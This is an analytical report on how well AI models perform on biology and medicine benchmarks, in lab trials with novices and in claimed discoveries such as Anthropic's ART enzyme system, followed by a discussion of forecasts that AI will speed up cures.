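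The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. Many of the questions fell outside a given person's specialty, but counting only the fifth of answers for which people rated their own expertise highest raised the human score to just 66.2%. Random guessing would score 50%. If all the wrong answers came from random guesses, people answered only about a third of the questions in that fifth without guessing, compared with about 63% of all questions for the models.

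A model could also score well if it had seen the papers in training. Luo and colleagues looked for statistical signs of memorised text and found none. The models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated beforehand. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered result, so they must have been using the background and methods as well.

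It is less clear that they understood the biology. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general learners of patterns. A model might have learned which results usually go with which methods without representing what causes what. Such knowledge is still useful for predicting results, but a scientist planning an experiment has to think of the possible results first, whereas BrainBench supplies the two results to choose between.

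### Problems at the laboratory bench

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Some questions include images, and a question may have several correct answers, all of which the model or person must select. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, experts averaged only 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own areas.

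*AI and Biological Risk* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their specialties. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outperformed them all. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places a newer model, Beam, among the best, but only on the questions without images, where experts scored 21.1%.

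The strict scoring makes the gap between GPT-5.5 and the experts look larger than it is. Suppose every question had five statements to accept or reject, and mistakes on them were independent. Experts who judged 74% of statements correctly would get all five right on 22% of questions (0.74⁵), and GPT-5.5, judging 88% correctly, would do so on about 52%. Its score would be more than twice the experts', although it judged only about a fifth more statements correctly. It would still make fewer than half as many mistakes.

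SecureBio's experts often answered only some of the questions, so "better than every expert" can rest on small samples. On World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about very rare knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. One expert scored higher but had answered only two questions. The test requires written answers, which SecureBio grades against a list of points, so GPT-5.5's lead over experts doesn't depend on multiple-choice options.

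Multiple choice matters more for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of research tasks from 2024 that includes reading figures, finding mistakes in laboratory instructions and working with DNA sequences. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tested 27 models on parts of LAB-Bench and other biology benchmarks, and found that the best models now beat the experts on several of the hardest tests. A model that can't solve a problem may still rule out three wrong answers, so a multiple-choice score can exaggerate how much the model would help in a laboratory.

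Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced most of the multiple-choice questions in *LABBench2*, which has more than 1,900 tasks. Scores fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. The new format explains only part of the drop, because the researchers also made the tasks more realistic. Models read a figure well when they received it as an image, less well when they had to find it in a full paper, and worst when they first had to find the paper. Retrieving exact information from specialised databases was among the hardest tasks, even for models with web search.

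The lower scores on LABBench2 show that a model can be superhuman on a narrow question but unreliable at finding the material it needs to answer a similar one. Biologists wouldn't necessarily do better, since the main results compare models with one another. The older tests are also becoming less useful for tracking progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult tasks.

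### Questions that the experts could not answer

*Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a harder test of Anthropic's own models. Its 99 questions about real biological datasets include which gene researchers had disabled in a group of cells and which human organ some cells came from. The answers are based on recorded facts about the samples, so they don't depend on one scientist's interpretation. Claude could install software and consult public databases, and it was graded only on its final answer.

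Up to five experts tried each of the 99 questions. At least one expert solved 76 of them, and none solved the other 23. Claude Mythos Preview was right 82.6% of the time on the first group and 29.6% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. Its overall score was therefore about 70%, while the experts together solved 77%. A typical expert working alone presumably did worse than the panel, so Anthropic's claim that its models match human experts seems fair for this kind of question.

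The 29.6% is less impressive than it sounds because the harder group consists of questions the experts had failed on, so their score there is zero by definition. If five experts each had a 20% chance of solving a question, all five would fail about a third of the time. As The Decoder points out, a larger or different panel might have solved some of the 23 questions.

Claude also couldn't reliably repeat many of its successes on the harder questions. It tried every question five times. Among the questions Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% of those in the first group at least four times. In the harder group, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice. A researcher who didn't already know the answer would have trouble telling those occasional correct answers from the wrong ones.

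Opus 4.6 solved some of the harder questions by recalling facts that a person would have had to gather from several databases. When it was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on. Both are strengths in research. But a test like this can include only questions whose answers somebody can check. Anthropic gives the example of the diabetes drug metformin. Scientists still haven't established its main target in the body, and finding it would be much better evidence of understanding biology than another correct answer about a labelled dataset.

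### Diagnosis

Choosing fair questions is also a problem in medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compared AI systems with doctors using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each started with a short description of the case, asked for more information, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. Microsoft's best system was right in 85.5% of cases, compared with 20% for a group of experienced doctors.

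However, the physicians could not use search engines or consult colleagues, as they normally would with a baffling patient. The cases were also unusual, which is why journals publish them. A system that excels at them might still order too many tests for ordinary patients, most of whom have common illnesses.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, first posted in 2024 and later extended. They gave OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians the written records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Using only the information available when each patient arrived, the model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two thirds of cases, and the physicians did so in about half. This is strong evidence about reasoning from records, though a doctor in the room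 can also see how ill the patient looks. The model is now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

Language models can diagnose cases well without improving the decisions of the people who use them. Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Bean and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between models alone and people using them in a study of about 1,300 members of the public. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of the test cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who looked for information in their usual way. Many of the models' users left out important details or didn't pick out the right suggestion.

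### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

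The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). One more completion in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

So few people finished that this result is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They decided to combine the results from all five tasks only after seeing how few people had finished. The combined analysis gives an estimated 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By that estimate, if 20% of beginners could complete a task without AI, about 28% would complete it with AI, but any figure from 15% to 52% would be compatible with the data.

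More detailed measurements suggest that the AI helped modestly, even though the number of people who finished hardly differed between the groups. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did it about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps.

One of the available models was o3, which had beaten 94% of the virologists on the VCT. Its high score and the small effect in the laboratory can both be real, because the two tests measure different things. In the VCT, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical terms. A beginner may not know which detail matters, may ask the wrong question and may not recognise a bad answer. The AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the other group, but the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or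 materials, so the group was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Some of the work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination or noticing when they are unhealthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The participants may not have used the models well, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But more practice might not have helped, because people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

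The trial measured how much models helped beginners, which is different from how much biology the models know. A trained biologist might gain much more from the same answers, because she could spot the mistakes and carry out the good suggestions.

The models used in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. Newer models with software for handling DNA should make fewer of the errors that held people back, since LABBench2 found that such tools greatly improved work with sequences. They would probably help less with manual skills. The estimated gain of 1.4 is therefore a poor guide to what beginners could do with AI today, and the upper limit of 2.6 applies only to the trial's conditions. No published trial of this kind appears to have used models from 2026.

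### Projecting the scores to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025 that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends biology scores into the future. Epoch AI first keeps only the results of models that were probably the best when they appeared. It then rescales each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1, and fits an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(t − m)])

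Here t is the date, m is the date when the score reaches 50%, and k sets how fast the score rises. On this curve, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones grows by the same factor every year. If a score rises from 20% to 50% in two years, that ratio goes from 1:4 to 1:1, so it doubles each year. Reaching 90%, or 9:1, then takes another 3.2 years.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Epoch AI's forecast |
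|---|---|---|
| PoseBusters-v2 | How a small molecule, such as a drug, fits onto a protein | Solved within a few years |
| ProtocolQA with open answers | Finding the mistake in laboratory instructions | Solved by 2030 |
| Interactions between proteins | Whether and how any two proteins bind | Later, and highly uncertain |

A model could solve one of these benchmarks without solving the problem behind it. Epoch AI notes that models were improving on PoseBusters but struggled to beat chance on a more realistic test of which small molecules bind to a protein. Isomorphic's claimed 50% on the hardest binding cases also suggests that models will still struggle with unfamiliar drugs after they have solved the standard tests.

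The method also can't forecast a benchmark until scores have begun to rise. In 2025 Epoch AI saw no clear progress on BixBench, which requires a full analysis of biological data. Seven months later, Mythos Preview solved most of Anthropic's questions about similar work. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the later result suggests that flat scores in 2025 were a poor reason to expect slow progress.

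Progress on laboratory instructions has been slower. OpenAI reported in early 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44% on ProtocolQA, while experts scored 54%. Epoch AI did not make a projection for the VCT, but the same formula suggests that models would not reach 90% on it until late 2032, because the ratio of right answers to wrong ones grew only about 1.4-fold between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Two scores are far too few for a serious forecast, and one much better model would bring the date forward by years. Still, scores in practical virology have clearly not risen as steeply as those in mathematics.

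Epoch AI expects AI to affect research less than it affects test scores, especially where people have to do experiments. Its *What will AI look like in 2030?* predicts that AI assistants will eventually make scientists 10% to 20% more productive at the tasks they help with. It bases this on studies of software developers, most of which found larger gains, though one of the most careful found that AI slowed developers down. Those studies used tools now far out of date, so the figure may be too low for work at a computer. For lab work, the wide interval in the trial by Hong and colleagues is consistent with a larger gain or with none.

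## AI systems in biological research

Some AI developers say that their systems now make discoveries, a bolder claim than that their models can answer biologists' questions or help beginners. To judge such a claim, it helps to ask who chose the question, who proposed the idea and who did the experiment.

| System | Who chose the question | Who proposed the idea | Who did the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
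| Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse | People named a disease | AI | People |
| AI co-scientist, from Google | People | AI, using published work | People |
| Biomni, from Stanford University | People | AI planned the analysis and the laboratory steps | People |
| GPT-5 with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks | People | AI chose the mixtures to try | Robots, with people preparing the materials |
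| Claude, designing proteins | People chose the targets | AI | Two outside laboratories |
| Claude, searching DNA databases | People named a type of enzyme | AI noticed a pattern | People |

### Ideas from published papers

FutureHouse gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina swallows the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells. In this disease the layer stops working properly and dies.

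Robin's agents reviewed 551 papers, suggested that a drug might help by making these cells clear waste better, and proposed candidates. People tested the candidates on cells in a dish, another agent analysed the results, and Robin used the analysis to suggest the next tests. According to the paper on Robin in *Nature* (2026), two candidates improved waste clearance. One was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

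At half an hour per paper, a person would need nearly seven working weeks to read 551 papers, so Robin saved a lot of time. The discovery is modest. Researchers had already studied drugs of ripasudil's type in macular degeneration, so the main novelty is choosing this drug for the dry form. Nobody tested whether either drug protects sight, and cells that clear waste faster in a dish may not live longer in an eye.

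Google's AI co-scientist, which the company introduced in February 2025, starts from a research goal in ordinary language. Some of its agents write hypotheses and others criticise them. The hypotheses then compete in pairs, with a language model as the judge, and receive Elo ratings like those of chess players. If two hypotheses have ratings A and B, the expected chance that the first one wins is

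P = 1 / [1 + 10^((B − A)/400)]

A hypothesis that leads another by 200 points has a 76% chance of being chosen over it. The top hypothesis is therefore the one the model tends to choose. It may be false, so people still have to test it.

Two outside scientists with early access checked the AI co-scientist against their own work. One of them, José Penadés of Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. His team had worked on the problem for about a decade and had found, but not yet published, that this DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into new cells. After two days, the system ranked the same explanation first.

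*New Scientist* then reported that the team had given the system a 2023 paper of theirs that already described how this DNA takes tails from viruses. Penadés acknowledged that all the pieces had already been published and that the system had put them together. Combining them is useful, but comparing two days with ten years is misleading because the system started with much of what the team had learned in those years.

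In a fairer comparison, Gary Peltz of Stanford used clusters of human liver cells to test five drugs for reducing liver scarring, three suggested by the AI co-scientist and two he chose himself. Two of the AI's three worked and neither of his did. This could easily be luck, because if two of the five drugs work, three picked at random will include both of them 30% of the time. A specialist also told *New Scientist* that the AI's drugs were already known to act against scarring.

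### Analysis, protocols and robots

Biomni combines hundreds of tools, software packages and datasets in one system, according to Anthropic's *Accelerating scientific research*. It is meant to save biologists from having to master many separate programs. Its developers' paper in *Science* (2026) reports that Biomni analysed 458 files of data from wearable sensors in under an hour, compared with an estimated 60 hours for a person. It also wrote a working protocol for cloning, in which a biologist inserts a piece of DNA into a larger one that bacteria will copy.

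Molecular biologists clone DNA all the time, so the cloning result is evidence of competence at routine work, but it added nothing to what biologists know. The 59-hour saving also applies only to the analysis. If a study needed 600 hours to collect data and 60 to analyse them, Biomni would shorten it by about 9%.

Agents can also fail at steps that look simple. In *Agents in biology*, Luebbert describes asking several agents, including Biomni and Claude, to retrieve genetic sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% when Luebbert's team gave them a conventional retrieval program, which always returns the same output for the same request. Such errors are easy to fix once someone notices them, but an agent working alone could base an entire analysis on an incomplete set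 of sequences.

OpenAI and Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to make protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. GPT-5 chose the reaction mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results in the next round. After six rounds and over 36,000 reaction conditions, the estimated cost of the protein had fallen by 40%.

A person preparing 100 reactions a day would need about a year to make that many, so the robots mattered at least as much as the model. The task also suited robots because the test protein glows, so a machine can quickly measure the yield from its brightness. Other statistical methods can also improve a recipe given thousands of measurements, so the 40% alone doesn't show how much GPT-5's knowledge of chemistry contributed. The result also doesn't show why the cheaper recipe works or whether it would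 be equally good for a different protein.

Much laboratory work is harder to automate. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively.

Anthropic used outside laboratories to test whether Claude could design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports the company's claim that Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives a hit rate of over 20% across all the targets for two of its models, though rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%.

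This is good evidence that Claude can design useful molecules, because it worked with little human help after the first prompt and the binding is a physical result. But most of the targets were common benchmarks in protein design, so there was plenty of published work to draw on. Binding to a target is also only an early step towards a drug.

### The enzyme system

Anthropic formed its own biology research group in spring 2026 and announced the group's first result on 23 September. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked it to look for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses.

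*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Claude received one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they found about 200,000 groups of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

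One report came from a side investigation, in which an agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme gene in a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. The agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing the report. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a second gene whose function is unknown, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short stretch of DNA.

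The array drew attention because it resembles the one in CRISPR. In CRISPR, bacteria store fragments of DNA from past viruses in an array and make short RNAs from it. These RNAs guide a cutting enzyme to matching DNA. Researchers turned this system into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guide RNAs.

ART lacks the cutting enzymes and other proteins that CRISPR uses, but Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that its array, like CRISPR's, produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from another group's experiment, these made up as much as 8% of a virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make so much of something useless. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the virus.

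Anthropic's public statements were bolder. Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new gene-editing mechanism, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Anthropic also said its first experiments suggest ART could be programmable, like CRISPR. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, found the results very interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, called the discovery of the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released.

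The search was also unreliable. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran it ten more times with the same system and instructions, and none found the repeats. If each search had more than about a 26% chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A search that takes less than a day could be worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of success, if someone can recognise the good report.

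Anthropic then tested seven of its models on the DNA itself. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the models had to use analysis tools to read the DNA from files, one model's rate fell to 32%. In 39% of those attempts, the model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat.

### Who found it first

Part of the system was already known. Infobae notes that a 2021 paper on a virus from American pig farms had identified the enzyme and proposed that an RNA was associated with it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledges this and claims only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the extra protein. In the same week as the announcement, a team that included Stanford researchers reported using a model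 trained only on DNA to find similar arrays beside a different family of enzymes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even the narrower claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article first published in *The New York Times*, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022 and has studied them with colleagues since. In 2023, a company he advised filed a patent that covers them and lists him as a co-inventor. He says his group recognised the array more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same infection data that Claude later used.

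The group had not published this, but other scientists knew about the work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years.

Mestre had also told Claude about the enzymes. Over three years, he and his colleagues used it to write code and draft manuscripts, and he gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. Reporters reviewed messages and files that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research. Mestre feared that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

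Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used his unpublished work.

In October Mestre told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not prove that it had. He now thought it more plausible that people had contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, also pointed to the team's expertise. Four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and the lead author used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

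The ten failed searches are some evidence against both of Mestre's explanations. If Claude had learned about the arrays from his drafts, or if the instructions had pointed towards them, more of the repeated searches should have succeeded. Claude's models also recognised the repeats easily when given the DNA, so they didn't need inside information. But a model may recall something from its training only occasionally, and people could have influenced the result in other ways, such as by choosing which of the 19 reports to pursue.

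Anthropic's report did not give the exact prompts. Publishing them and the agents' full records would let outsiders check how much guidance Claude had. Anthropic could also repeat the search many times with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group recognised the array. If that model sometimes found the repeats, the discovery could be explained without leaked drafts.

For now, it seems likely that Mestre's group knew about the system first and that Anthropic was the first to describe it publicly. No one has yet proven whether Claude found it independently. When CNN reported on the dispute in October, neither side had published its findings in a peer-reviewed journal. Similar disputes are likely because many scientists now discuss unpublished work with chatbots. Mestre is moving his projects to other companies' models.

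### What people still contribute

In all these cases, AI saved time on reading, analysis or search, while people chose the problem and usually did the experiments. Jonah Cool of Anthropic described much the same division of labour in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). He expected agents to take over slow analysis and coordination so that people could potentially make the discoveries. By September, however, Anthropic was crediting Claude itself with a discovery.

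Claude received a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting. Gustavo Sudre, who studies AI and brain imaging at King's College London, calls this "a real shift" from asking a model to analyse a particular dataset, but he also says that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Finkelstein thinks AI is best at finding rare things in large amounts of data, because it can follow a huge number of dead ends that would bore a person. That is valuable in biology, where databases contain billions of sequences that nobody has examined, but it helps much less when the missing fact isn't in any database.

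Finding the main target of the diabetes drug metformin, which is still unknown, would be a far more convincing discovery. An AI system would name a protein as the target and explain how the drug acts on it. Before anyone tested the prediction, the system's developers would publish it with the prompts and all the other candidates, so that readers could count the failed guesses as well as a correct one. Specialists would make their own predictions from the same information.

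Two laboratories with no stake in the system could then alter the protein in mice so that it worked normally but no longer responded to metformin. If the AI were right, metformin would lose most of its effect on blood sugar in these mice but not in unaltered ones. Tests in human cells would have to show the same mechanism. Such a result would be hard to attribute to a forgotten paper or a scientist's uploaded draft, especially if the specialists had predicted something else. People would still have chosen the question and handled the mice, but the AI would have explained a mechanism in human biology that the experts had missed.

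## From discoveries to cures

After biologists find a protein that a drug could act on, somebody still has to make a molecule that changes the disease safely and prove in trials that patients benefit, and most attempts fail. Predictions that AI will end disease therefore depend on how much AI speeds up discovery and how much of that gain remains after the trials. Amodei's 2024 essay covers both in unusual detail. He thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

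### Ten times as many discoveries

Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, about one a year. Most are general tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR, so each one speeds up many later projects. He thinks that if such discoveries came ten times as often, most other advances in medicine would follow.

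Amodei gives several reasons why more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries. The same few researchers often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects were often small and unfashionable, so lack of money can't have been the main obstacle. And because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many copies of an AI could work on them at once. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods. A program that only analysed other people's data would speed up research much less.

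The history of CRISPR only partly supports Amodei. In 2005, researchers compared fragments of bacterial DNA with viruses that other laboratories had sequenced, and worked out that bacteria were storing pieces of viral DNA. A genius in 1987 would have had far fewer sequences to compare. Showing that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place took another seven years, and abler researchers might have done that much sooner. Amodei's other evidence also comes from past successes, and it leaves out the many small, unfashionable projects that presumably failed and went unrecorded.

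Amodei expects AI to speed up progress by a factor of ten rather than a hundred because cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, clean data are scarce, and the body is so complex that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A project that needs ten four-month mouse experiments in sequence will take more than three years, however many AI systems work on it. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because so much could happen in parallel, but he is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one.

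Amodei said in a July 2026 interview with the medical news site STAT that AI has not yet reached the tenfold rate, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research. At an Anthropic event on 30 June, he had said he did not expect the compression within two years and that it "may" come a decade from now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*.

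By November he sounded far more confident, though he was speaking to people he hoped would buy shares. In a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*). This is hard to reconcile with his statement in June that the acceleration itself may take ten years to arrive, since the cures depend on it.

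### Experiments take time

The science writer Niko McCarty replied to Amodei's essay in *Levers for Biological Progress*, an article for Asimov Press. McCarty says the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, because it limits how many ideas anyone can test. Most molecular biology begins with copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day.

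Materials also cost money. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but it has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, so its DNA costs about $300. An AI could design 10,000 such proteins in an afternoon, but the DNA to test them would cost about $3 million.

The results can be hard to interpret as well. McCarty describes an experiment in which researchers deleted a major gene, Akt1, from mice. About 40% died as newborns, and the other 60% survived and appeared entirely normal. Other proteins can often compensate for a missing one, so even deleting a gene may not have a single predictable result. He also quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with the reaction. To find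 the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film on the dish.

Engineers may be able to relax some of these limits. The salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as the *E. coli* that laboratories normally use, so switching could shorten many experiments by a day or two. Amodei expects AI to find ways around physical limits over time. He and McCarty disagree mainly about what has to come first. McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before AI can do much more, whereas Amodei expects AI to invent them.

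Robots are not ready to do most of this work. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* finds that laboratory automation is advancing but has not yet had a transformative effect. In September, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, similarly said that using AI to automate laboratory work was in its "very early innings", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Anthropic has built its own laboratory for physical experiments, which suggests it takes this bottleneck seriously.

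Missing data are a further obstacle. Transformer points out that cancer has no equivalent of the database of measured structures from which AlphaFold learned. Cancer is also more than 200 diseases, and treatments range from small molecules to living cells. Doctors can sample a tumour to learn why it stopped responding to a drug, but measuring a cell's contents kills it, so nobody can watch the same cells become resistant. Older records are often incomplete or too disorganised to use. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, adds that researchers can't scale up some measurements, such as how long a monkey lives.

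The microbiologist Anirban Mahapatra writes in the Hindustan Times that scientists identified KRAS, a protein whose faulty forms drive many cancers, nearly forty years before regulators approved the first drug aimed directly at it, in 2021. The protein is smooth and compact, with almost nowhere for a drug to attach. AI might well have shortened the search for a drug, since finding a hidden pocket on a protein is a problem about shapes.

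Alzheimer's disease looks harder. For decades researchers concentrated on amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain. But some people with a lot of amyloid never develop dementia, and newer drugs that can clear it slow the decline only modestly. One explanation for the drugs' modest effect is that treatment starts too late. To test this, researchers have to treat people who have no symptoms and then wait to see who becomes ill, and a smarter analyst would have to wait just as long. Amodei is still optimistic, because he thinks better measuring tools could reveal the cause and prevention might then be fairly simple.

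### What tenfold faster discovery would do

OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) reports that clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average. Suppose that discovering a drug and testing it in the laboratory takes another five. If AI makes discovery s times faster and leaves the trials alone, the total is

years = 5/s + 7.5

When s is 1, this gives 12.5 years, and when s is 10, it gives 8. Tenfold faster discovery would therefore get a drug to patients only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant discovery would leave 7.5 years, or about 1.7 times as fast as today. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI could shorten the trials themselves by more than 20%, for example by finding suitable patients sooner. With tenfold faster discovery, a 20% cut would bring the total to 6.5 years, still more than half of today's 12.5.

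Amodei has an answer to this. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so that researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The statistics support him. For a trial with two equal groups, a common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each is

n = 16 / d²

where d is the average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 people in each group. One that works four times as well needs 25.

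As an example of a fast trial, he cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months and could have approved in about two. The vaccines worked extremely well, but the trials were also fast because the virus was spreading quickly. In the trial of the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, 170 of about 43,000 volunteers caught the disease within a few months, 162 of them in the placebo group. If the disease had taken ten years to appear, an equally good vaccine would have needed a far longer trial.

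Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, makes the same objection in Transformer. To find out whether a cancer treatment keeps patients in remission for five years, researchers have to wait five years, however well it works. Both she and Amodei want better biomarkers, which are measurements, such as blood tests, that show early whether a treatment is working. Powerful AI might help to find them. But researchers can only confirm that a biomarker predicts survival by following patients until some of them die, so the first trials would still take as long as they do now.

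The better defence of Amodei's forecast is that it concerns how much progress happens, not how long each drug takes. If ten times as many good candidates enter trials every year, ten times as many treatments will eventually come out every year, even if each drug still takes as long to develop.

How much patients would notice within a decade depends on the length of the delay. Suppose that powerful AI arrives today and immediately makes discovery ten times as productive, so that finding a candidate takes half a year. Until the first of these new treatments finish their trials, patients get only treatments that were already in development, at the old rate. After that, new treatments reach them at ten times the old rate.

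| Average length of trials | First treatments from AI | Years' worth of new treatments within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years | after 8 years | 28 |
| 5 years | after 5.5 years | about 50 |
| 2.5 years | after 3 years | 73 |
| 1 year | after 1.5 years | about 87 |

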